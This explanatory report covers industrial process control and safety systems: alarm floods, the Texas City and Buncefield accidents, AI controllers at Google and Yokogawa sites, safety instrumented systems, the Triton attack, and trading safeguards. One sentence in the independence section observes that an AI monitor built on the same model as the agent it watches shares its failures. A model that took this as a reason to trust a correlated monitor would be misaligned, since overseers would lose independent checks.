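When the plant is running steadily, the operator rarely moves a valve. The operator watches trends, responds to alarms, adjusts set points and limits, and sends colleagues outside to check equipment. Operators do much more by hand when a unit starts up, shuts down or behaves strangely. Some control loops are never stable enough to leave alone, and industry experts have estimated that up to 30 percent of loops run in manual mode. Operators therefore supervise some of the process and control the rest directly, and the direct work tends to be what engineers found hardest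 to automate, as Bainbridge described.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An outlet valve on one of its vessels had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could not get out.

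The vessel's relief valves released the excess into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum that separates liquid from the gas overfilled, and the liquid broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 1:23 pm, about five hours after the trouble began. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and repairs cost about £48 million.

In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms. Even if they had split these evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each alarm. The system's designers had given 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the label did little to help the operators decide which to deal with first.

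This was partly a side effect of computer control. On an old panel, every alarm needed its own wiring and lamp, so engineers had to decide whether each was worth the expense. In a distributed control system, an alarm is a software setting that costs almost nothing to add. Each alarm may be sensible by itself, but a single fault can trigger hundreds of them.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists among the failings "attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down" and screens that gave no overview of the process. With an overview, the operators might have noticed that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, without working through the alarms one by one.

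Among the lessons in IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, is that a plant should have no more alarms than its console operator can effectively monitor. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of industrial companies, put numbers on this in a guide known as EEMUA 191:

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
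|---|---|---|
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Less than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators are likely to give up on the alarms |
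| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Even half the alarms at Milford Haven would have been too many for one operator. To meet the targets, engineers remove alarms that require no action, reserve high priority for the few that are urgent, and suppress alarms that result from another fault.

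The guide is voluntary, and plants have been slow to meet it. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes how the refining company Rompetrol Rafinare used Emerson's software to bring its alarms into line with EEMUA 191. Emerson has a commercial interest in the story, but if the refinery could cut its alarms by more than 95 percent over 25 years after the guide came out, its operators must have been getting far too many until then.

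### Texas City: a tower that seemed to be emptying

On March 23, 2005, the console operator at BP's Texas City refinery had too few warnings, whereas the operators at Milford Haven had too many. The main reading at Texas City was also wrong.

The crew was restarting a unit that included a distillation tower. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in while the valve that should have drained it stayed closed. Liquid normally filled the bottom 6.5 feet of the tower, but that day it reached 158 feet without the operators knowing, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. It then spilled into the relief system and shot out of a vent stack. The vapour exploded at 1:20 pm. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents.

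The level transmitter showed about 8 feet shortly before the explosion, and the reading had been falling. The instrument measured the level by the buoyancy of a cylinder near the bottom of the tower. Once the cylinder was submerged, adding more liquid did not change the reading. But as the liquid heated up, it became less dense and pushed up on the cylinder less, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Technicians had also calibrated the instrument with a setting from a data sheet that BP had probably not updated since 1975.

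A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower's sight glass was too dirty to read. Another alarm had gone off during the night, but crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it during startup. The operator could still have found the problem by comparing the flow in with the flow out, but the control system showed them on different screens. The tower also had no automatic device to cut off the feed when the level got too high. Plants now often use a separate shutdown system for this.

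One console operator was running three process units, because BP had cut a second position to save money. The unit's supervisor left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over. Operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the CSB concluded that fatigue contributed to the mistakes. At the time, the oil and chemical industry had no widely used guidelines on fatigue, although transport workers had legal limits on their hours.

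PBS's *Cost Cutting Led to BP Refinery Fire, Report Concludes* says the CSB blamed cost-cutting at the refinery. A rough calculation suggests that cutting the second operator position was a bad decision for BP even financially. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people. If each cost $100,000 a year, the second position would have cost $500,000 a year. The accident cost BP at least $1.5 billion, so the position would have paid for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such an accident by one in 3,000. A second operator would have seen the same false reading, but might have had time to notice that three hours' worth of liquid was unaccounted for.

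In the cost model, BP's cuts lowered *q*, the share of errors that people catch, while the plant's safety still relied on people, unlike cuts that remove a person after something better is installed. In CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the board called on the US workplace safety regulator to make companies assess how downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety. It also recommended that the oil industry's trade association and the steelworkers' union lead work on a fatigue standard, according to ISHN's *Oil industry, union joins forces on fatigue standard*. By April 2025, the board had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after the explosion, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

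### Google's data centres: from advice to control

Cooling a data centre is a process control problem, with pumps, chillers and cooling towers in place of distillation columns. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. By 2018 the system was applying the settings directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators prompted the change. They had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The direct system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and few people would want to approve each one.

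In each cycle, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the one predicted to use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. It sends the action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

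If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically to the conventional rules that ran the cooling before. Operators can also make that switch at any time. The handover is gradual to avoid a sudden change to the equipment. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Google reported that the system cut the energy needed for a given amount of cooling by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. The figures cover only cooling and compare the data centres with their own past performance, so other improvements could explain part of the gain.

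Google added these safeguards without a regulator's order. This fits the view that firms pay for engineered controls when they bear the loss, since an overheated data centre would interrupt Google's own services. Google also had an unusually good fallback, because the old control rules still worked and, unlike an operator's skills, did not deteriorate through disuse.

### A distillation column in Japan

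The fallback was weaker at a Japanese chemical plant owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials. There, Yokogawa used AI to control a distillation column that conventional automation had not been able to manage. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Experienced operators had adjusted the valves by hand because rain or snow could suddenly upset the column, and because they had to balance product quality, the liquid level and the use of waste heat.

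Yokogawa trained the controller with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. The training used a simulator built from the plant's design data, where mistakes were harmless. Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. This resembles the trial in which Piedmont Airlines carried TCAS with the display hidden from the pilots. The controller began moving the valves only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, and there was a plan for what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

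The controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, and Yokogawa reported that "only monitoring was needed". The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the plant adopted the controller for regular use. By then it had worked for almost a year, through a temperature range of about 40°C, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to keep the column's liquid level steady, so the saving for the whole plant would be much smaller.

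The companies also count the lighter workload as a safety gain, because operators no longer have to adjust the valves around the clock. This is plausible, given fatigue's role at Texas City. But if the AI fails, a person has to take over a task that was too difficult for ordinary automation. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at ENEOS Materials, mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as one reason to welcome the AI. Once nobody can run the column by hand, the sensible response to an AI failure will be to shut the column down, which is safe but stops production.

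### AI control in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since moved to larger plants. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were working together at Fadhili, a Saudi gas plant owned by the state oil company Aramco. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not general-purpose agents that use language models. They control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, trained them on a simulator first and kept the plant's existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and about 5 percent in electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

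In November 2026 AI control became a standard function of CENTUM, the distributed control system Yokogawa has sold since 1975, according to the company's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's AI-written article *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that operators follow the new controller from their usual console much as they would a PID loop. The familiar display makes the controller easier to adopt, but it could also encourage operators to trust it as much as a rule whose behaviour they know well.

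Competitors are moving the same way. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced a product for "autonomous control room operations" at the petrochemical company Borouge International (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). Li Hui, who founded a Chinese company that sells AI control for factories and data centres, told an interviewer that early customers had thought the idea was just a story (Xinhua, *深度智控*, 2026). His company trains its models together with equations for the physical equipment, which makes it harder for them to recommend something impossible. Aramco invested in the company in 2026.

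Suppliers intend to extend autonomy beyond single units. In a release carried by Medianet (2025), Yokogawa describes the final stage as "complete autonomy throughout a value chain", though it calls this an ideal. Deployments so far are much narrower, and the published results come almost entirely from the companies that sell or use the technology.

### Human responsibility in the 2025 guidance

In December 2025, nine cyber security and law enforcement agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. BP was among the companies that contributed.

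The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control "without a human in the loop". They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices. That is a good reason for caution, but also for doubting that a person watching will be enough. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in. This is closer to supervisory control than to approval of every action. The person would still need a trustworthy reading, which the Texas City operator did not have.

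The agencies are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems, because the models can invent plausible but false information. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance what drop in performance will trigger the switch. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can overload operators, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

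Google's cooling system already had most of these features in 2018. The Japanese column kept its existing safety functions, but its operators have to maintain a manual skill they seldom use. The guidance is voluntary, so a plant can ignore it and let this skill fade.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety in the plant. They extend this responsibility beyond the console operator to senior executives, engineers, security staff and suppliers, who should all have defined roles from the purchase of an AI system onward. At Texas City, managers had decided how many people sat at the console and how long they worked, and the operator could not change those decisions by the time the tower began to fill.

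## Safety instrumented systems: a separate machine that shuts the plant down

Texas City had no automatic device to stop the feed when the tower got too full. A *safety instrumented system* does this job, using its own sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute, and the safety system acts only when it has to stop the plant.

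### From sensor to valve

On a distillation tower, a level sensor sends its reading to a *logic solver*, a small computer or electrical circuit that compares it with a fixed limit. If the liquid is too high, the logic solver cuts the power that holds open a valve on the feed line, and a spring pushes the valve shut. Engineers call this a *trip*. A cut cable or a failed power supply also closes the valve, so the plant loses some production but isn't left unprotected.

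A stuck sensor is more dangerous, because the logic solver still receives a normal reading. Many plants therefore use three sensors and trip when any two show a high level. If each sensor independently misses a high level 2 percent of the time, the chance that at least two miss it is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. A single faulty sensor also can't shut the plant down. The original MCAS, by contrast, acted on one sensor at a time.

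The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to the process industry. Experts from chemical and petrochemical companies wrote it for the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published it in 2003 and revised it in 2016. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 text. That text normally requires a plant to stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets the system. It also requires a manual way to trip the valves without the logic solver, such as an emergency stop button.

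Designers must define the safe state for each hazard and check that these states are safe in combination. Shutting down one unit may send its gas to the flare, which is harmless unless several units do this at once and overload the flare.

### What each safeguard is worth

The standard grades automatic safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* by their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a function fails when it is needed. The table compares these levels with two weaker safeguards.

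| Safeguard | Chance of failure when needed | Divides the accident rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system, used as a safeguard | More than 1 in 10 | Less than 10 |
| Operator answering an alarm | About 1 in 10, in good conditions | About 10 |
| Safety integrity level 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| Safety integrity level 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Safety integrity level 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
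| Safety integrity level 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers often choose the level with *layer-of-protection analysis*. They estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the failure probability of each independent safeguard, and compare the result with the accident rate the company will accept.

Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years. The standard lets a company assume no better than about one dangerous failure in 11 years for an ordinary control system. If an operator fails to answer the high-level alarm one time in ten, the tank will overflow once in 100 years. A company that will accept one overflow in 20,000 years needs a trip that divides that rate by 200, which means level 2. But if the alarm uses the same gauge as the level control, a stuck gauge disables both, so the company can't count the alarm as protection. The trip must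 then divide the rate by 2,000, which means level 3.

Each level is harder to reach and maintain than the one below. Most safety instrumented systems in British chemical and petrochemical plants are at level 1 or 2, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007). The standard advises companies to avoid level 4 where they reasonably can, by making the process itself safer or adding other safeguards.

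Even the modest credit given for an operator's response to an alarm depends on the circumstances. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular alarm deserves that credit. The analyst compares the time available with the time an operator needs to decide and act, then adjusts for working conditions that affect performance. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some analysts give no credit and others divide the accident rate by more than ten. The operators at Milford Haven would have deserved little or no credit because they were flooded with alarms.

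Boeing's original hazard rating for MCAS made sense only if crews failed a thousand times less often than process engineers usually assume operators do when responding to an alarm.

### Why independence matters so much

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Let *f* be the number of control failures per year, *p* the chance that the trip fails for reasons of its own, and *s* the share of control failures that also disable the trip. The accident rate is then

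*f* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*)

Suppose the control system fails once in ten years and the trip fails once in a hundred demands. If the two share no faults, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If a tenth of control failures also disable the trip, the rate is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, about eleven times as high.

| Trip fails for its own reasons | Control failures that also disable the trip | Accident rate |
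|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in about 500 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Once in about 92 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Once in about 99 years |

In the last row, making the trip ten times more reliable barely reduces the accident rate. Even a trip that never failed by itself would leave one accident in 100 years, because a tenth of control failures would still disable it. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard that shares faults with the system it guards, including an AI monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches.

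Common-cause failures can come from a shared power supply, a bug in shared software or a technician who makes the same mistake on both systems. The standard requires companies to look for such links and gives the example of material that plugs both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. A company must keep its ordinary control system separate enough that the safety functions still work when the control system fails, unless it builds the control system to the safety standard too. The two systems may share a sensor or valve whose failure would both upset the process and impair the automatic shutdown, but only if analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

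The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists other practical reasons for separation. Engineers change control software far more often than safety software, and separation lets them change it without touching the trips. Separation also makes the safety system easier to test, easier to secure and quicker to analyse.

### Buncefield: two safeguards, both out of action

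On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, northwest of London. A gauge with three alarms sent the tank's level to the control room. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority (the safety and environmental regulators), explains why neither the gauge nor the switch worked.

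The gauge stuck at 3:05 am. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The supervisors were used to relying on the alarms. The petrol rose past the switch, which did nothing, and the tank overflowed at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6 am, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody, partly because the neighbouring business estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

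The switch had a lever for testing. A technician was supposed to raise the lever, check that the alarm circuit responded, return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. The lever also had a lower position, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels as well as high ones. On a tank that needed only high-level protection, this position disabled the switch. TAV had not explained what the padlock was for, and Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test, leaving the switch disabled.

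The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck. One supervisor had asked for a second independent switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The control screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

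Poor maintenance was the common cause of both failures, though the gauge and the switch were different devices that failed for different immediate reasons. The same site managers were responsible for both, and the same contractor maintained the gauge and supplied the switch. A diagram of the equipment would still have shown two independent safeguards. The regulators point out that the faults also made each other worse, because each fault made the site depend more on the other device.

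The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board was also concerned that the operator could be a common cause of failure. If the gauge and the final alarm both need the same person to respond, anything that distracts that person can defeat both. The board therefore recommended that large petrol depots fit automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Tank 912 already had something close to this, so the board also asked companies to review how they maintained and tested such equipment.

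### Bypasses and missed tests

Technicians need to test sensors and valves without shutting down the plant, so they temporarily bypass the trip. Under IEC 61511, designers should provide for these bypasses and include an alarm that shows when one is on. If staff bypass a trip for four days a year, it is unavailable about 1 percent of the time. That doubles the failure probability of a trip that would otherwise fail once in a hundred demands.

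When a company finds a dangerous fault in a trip that has no backup, the standard requires it either to put the process in a safe state or to repair the fault within a set time while other measures provide at least as much protection. Staff at Buncefield did neither in 2004. They knew by early April that Tank 912's previous switch was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until July. A busy neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. Over ten years of service, nine months without protection would by itself give a failure probability of 7.5 percent, so even an otherwise perfect switch could reach only level 1.

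Some faults stay hidden until a demand or a test reveals them. Engineers call a full test of a safety function a *proof test*. If hidden faults occur at a rate of *r* per year and technicians test every *T* years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand is roughly *rT*/2. With one hidden fault in 50 years and annual tests, the probability is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing the same hardware only every five years raises it to about 0.05, and the accident rate rises in proportion.

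*CYBER and IEC61511* (De Salis, 2021), a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes how easily people can overlook test intervals when they replace safety equipment. One weekend at a British plant, a controller for several safety functions broke down. The maintenance engineer installed a replacement from the stores, made by a different manufacturer but certified to the same level. He did not know that he needed to change the test interval for the new model until a government inspector asked him a week later how he had done so.

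Testing can also be dangerous, because to check a high-level switch completely, staff have to fill the tank to the level the switch exists to prevent. The Buncefield board noted that people were often reluctant to do this. It suggested sensors that detect their own faults, and a small external tank in which staff could test the switch safely. The standard can specify how often to test, but the plant must keep paying people to do it for years, even though the machine almost never acts.

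### An attack on the safety system itself

The calculations above treat failures as accidents, but an attacker can look for anything two safeguards share and use it to break both. In August 2017, attackers used malware against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which SecurityWeek places in Saudi Arabia. Unlike most intrusions, the attack appeared intended to cause physical damage by disabling the safety system, according to RFE/RL (2020). The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it said had built the tools.

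The malware reached the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. Several of them went into a fail-safe state, and the plant shut down automatically, according to Dark Reading's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware*. Designing equipment to stop when something is wrong therefore helped even after the barrier around it had failed. Relying on this would be unwise, since a more careful attacker might have disabled the controllers without stopping the plant.

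The controllers were Triconex units, sold as a stand-alone safety system to work alongside other companies' control systems. Buying the control and safety systems from different manufacturers guards against a shared design fault, but it does not protect a safety system that an intruder can reach over a network. De Salis argues that plants need some safeguards that a hacker cannot affect, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure. He also wants different kinds of safeguards, so that a technique that defeats one will not defeat the rest.

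### The dispute over merging the two systems

Manufacturers now offer several degrees of separation, which the 61508 Association groups into four designs:

| Design | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes engineering tools, but not logic solvers |
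| Common | The same logic solver |

Cost is the main argument for integration. Supporters claimed it could cut total cost of ownership by 30 percent or more, according to Automation World's *The great safety debate*, written around 2007. Companies need fewer spare parts, less training and less engineering work to connect the systems, and they have only one supplier to call when something breaks.

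Rockwell Automation's *How integrated SIS can boost efficiency* argues that integration also helps safety, because operators who see data from the control and safety systems on one screen can tell how close the process is to a trip and act before it happens. Rockwell sells such systems, but the point is sound. However, a simple data link can provide much of the same information without a shared logic solver.

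ABB, a Swiss-based manufacturer that sells a common design for control and safety, argued that memory partitions and other software barriers keep its safety programs apart from its control programs. An independent body had certified the product. ABB also complained that much of the public debate came from suppliers defending their own products, which was fair, but ABB was doing the same. Its largest customer for the design, Dow Chemical, had combined control and safety for years and helped to develop the system, so at least one large, experienced company found the common design acceptable.

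Lawrence Beckman, a safety engineer who had worked for Triconex, replied that safety systems work because they are simple, and that a combined system is too complex to trust. He also worried that someone changing the control software could alter a trip by mistake. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* notes that separate hardware does not remove every shared fault, because the same software bug can affect two separate logic solvers.

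De Salis warns about the commercial pressure behind these designs. It is cheaper for a manufacturer to mass-produce one controller for both jobs, and for a plant to stock one kind of spare. He argues that, on close examination, little of the promised benefit is real. He describes an accident in Argentina in which hackers explored a network of controllers from one manufacturer and noticed that some had extra software barriers. They inferred from the barriers which controllers mattered most, and attacked those too. De Salis does not name the plant or give a date, so the story is hard to check, but the weakness is plausible.

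Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, go further and recommend strict separation, with safety systems that avoid software wherever possible. They cite a 2018 survey of people who design software for embedded devices, in which 43 percent did not have colleagues regularly review their code. The survey covered many industries, not just certified safety systems, which face stricter checks. The finding is a reason to examine a supplier's claims carefully, but it is weak evidence about any particular product.

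Much of the disagreement is over the size of *s*, the share of control failures that also disable the trip. In the earlier example, if merging the systems saves $100,000 a year but raises *s* from zero to 0.1, the plant can expect 0.0099 more accidents a year. Merging then loses money if an accident costs more than about $10 million. If good engineering keeps *s* to 0.001, that threshold rises to about $1 billion. The Texas City accident cost BP more than $1 billion. But major accidents are rare, so neither side can easily measure *s*, and a certificate shows only that a product met the standard's tests.

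Combining the control and safety systems may also save less than it seems to. A company that wants to do this has to analyse every shared part, and *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* reports that after this extensive work, companies usually keep the two systems completely separate.

Most plants have kept separate logic solvers for control and safety but linked the two systems more closely. Around 2007, a Siemens manager estimated that interfaced designs had 60 to 80 percent of the market and integrated ones 20 to 30 percent, with little demand for a single box. A decade later, the 61508 Association found that integrated designs were increasingly common but shared logic solvers were still rare. Ayala's *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats* describes a slow move towards integration over 30 years.

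### Who wanted the systems kept apart

Some buyers chose to keep their control and safety systems separate without a regulator ordering it. ExxonMobil, Shell and Petro-Canada preferred separate systems for their Canadian operations, although the standard allowed them to combine the two. A consultant told Automation World that about a third of the users he had spoken to would never combine them. Like Google with its data centres, these companies bear much of the loss when a safeguard fails. Industry experts also wrote the standard.

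US and British law gave IEC 61511 more force. A 1992 US rule requires companies that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to show that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. In 2000 the US workplace regulator accepted the American forerunner of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. British law requires operators of major hazard sites to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The Buncefield board expected regulators to treat its recommendations as the minimum needed to comply with that law, so it did not ask for a new one.

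Before the Buncefield explosion, guidance for fuel depots recognised the benefit of an independent high-level alarm but generally did not require automatic shutdown at depots with staff on site. The board cited an American operator's figures of one overfill in every 3,300 fillings, or about one every nine years for a tank filled daily. Even after the explosion, a joint task group of industry and regulators did not recommend automatic protection. The board insisted on it, while admitting that this was a much higher standard than most depots met. Industry and regulators later produced guidance that addressed all 25 of the board's recommendations, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

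Insurers also have reason to care, because they pay for much of the damage. The industrial insurer FM publishes its own engineering guidance on safety controls, but such guidance is weak evidence that insurers caused the separation. There is much clearer evidence for the influence of accidents and regulators.

Buncefield's owners had installed an automatic switch before all depots were required to have one, but they failed to look after it. The sentencing judge said the failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cost-cutting. Total UK, which ran the site, paid fines of £2.6 million. TAV and Motherwell, whose mistakes over the padlock had left the switch disabled, were fined £1,000 each.

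## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Buncefield's owners installed an automatic safeguard before the law required it, and Knight Capital lacked one that the law had required for a year. No simple rule covers both, though the eight cases share some patterns.

| Case | What machines took over | Cost or speed | What people do now | Automated limit | Before or after a disaster | Who required it |
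|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges | Matching orders | Both | Run auctions, halt trading, cancel bad trades | Pause in automatic execution after a sharp price move | Before | The NYSE itself |
| Trading halts | Buying and selling within fractions of a second | Speed | Decide during a halt whether to trade again | Circuit breakers and price bands | CME's pause before; stock market rules after 1987 and 2010 | CME itself; the SEC and stock exchanges |
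| Brokers' orders | Splitting orders and sending them out | Both | Set limits, watch positions, cut off faulty systems | Pre-trade risk controls | SEC rule before Knight's loss; Citigroup's London basket limit after its error | The SEC; Citigroup itself |
| Airline crews | Navigation, engine monitoring, most of the flying | Cost | Two pilots supervise and take over | Flight-limit protection on newer jets | No single disaster | Manufacturers |
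| MCAS | Pushing the nose down in rare conditions | Cost | Pilots train to recognise and stop it | Sensor comparison and a single activation | After two crashes | The FAA and other regulators |
| Collision avoidance and Autoland | Choosing the escape, and sometimes flying it | Speed | Obey TCAS; override Auto GCAS if necessary | The system itself | TCAS and Auto GCAS after crashes; Autoland after no single crash | Congress for TCAS; the US Air Force for Auto GCAS; nobody for Autoland |
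| Process control | Valve movements, then set points | Cost | One operator supervises hundreds of loops | Bounds on AI controllers' settings | Before | Plant and data centre owners |
| Safety instrumented systems | Emergency shutdown | Neither; reliability | Test, maintain and bypass the trips | Automatic trip | Buncefield's switch before; a general requirement for large petrol depots after | The owners, then regulators |

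### Speed and the single action

People stop approving individual actions once a machine acts faster than they can judge. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that, until about a decade earlier, several people handled most US exchange orders by telephone and paper. Each knew roughly the current market price and could spot a clerical error. People cannot make these checks when trades take microseconds, so traders have to write their instructions before the day begins, as Yesha Yadav explains in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016). An earlier Chicago Fed letter lists decisions people still make, including how to test a trading program, who may use it and when to turn it on or off.

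Airliners still have two pilots, although machines fly them most of the time and the pilots don't approve each movement of the control surfaces. The pilots stay because somebody has to choose a diversion airport, notice that a colleague is ill or take over when the automation disconnects, and most of those jobs allow at least a minute or two. When only seconds remain, as in a TCAS encounter, the machine decides in the cockpit too. How quickly a decision must be made therefore predicts fairly well who makes it, but is a poor guide to how many people an industry will keep.

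Human checks also disappear where people have enough time to review each decision. Google's operators had five minutes for each cooling decision, but if each review took two minutes, reviewing a day's decisions would take 9.6 hours of work at every site.

### Limits before and after losses

Of the compulsory limits in the table, only the Market Access Rule clearly came before the disaster it might have prevented. Voluntary limits, such as the CME's five-second pause and Google's bounds on its AI, often came earlier.

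The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule before Knight's loss because it was concerned about a different danger. According to the Chicago Fed, there were reports that some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without adequate checks, and the SEC wanted those brokers to control the risk. The rule also covered brokers' own systems, so it already applied to Knight when the loss happened.

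Companies and regulators can therefore act before a disaster, but the record has few examples of a government forcing a whole industry to pay for a safeguard against something that has not yet happened to anyone.

### What firms buy for themselves

Knight had a strong financial reason to install a cheap limit on its total position and did not. It may have been unusually careless, but the Chicago Fed's researchers found similar weaknesses elsewhere when they interviewed more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and software vendors. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems put some strategies through fewer checks than others, which they said saved time. A few put changes to old code into live trading within minutes. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange interviewed, had experienced at least one runaway algorithm.

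A futures industry survey gives a better impression of firms' safeguards. According to Markets Media, every trading firm that replied limited order size in some way and automatically restricted repeated orders. Both findings can be true, because a firm can have checks on all its strategies but fewer on its fastest ones. The survey came from a trade association whose members were facing new regulation, and its results leave out firms that didn't reply.

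The cost of delay helps explain the thinning of checks. In fast markets, much of that cost comes from falling behind rivals. Suppose a check prevents one cent of expected loss per order, but a firm that adopts it alone misses trades worth two cents per order. The firm will skip the check, even if it bears all the losses from its own errors. If every firm adopts the same check, none falls behind and each gains almost the full cent, so a common rule can make them all better off. This may be one reason why people at every level of the industry told the researchers that they looked to regulators to set standards and monitor compliance.

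Delay probably doesn't explain the failure at Knight, though, where the problem was that nobody had anticipated it. One firm in the Chicago Fed's interviews added checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but then a second algorithm ran out of control because someone had introduced a new bug while fixing the first.

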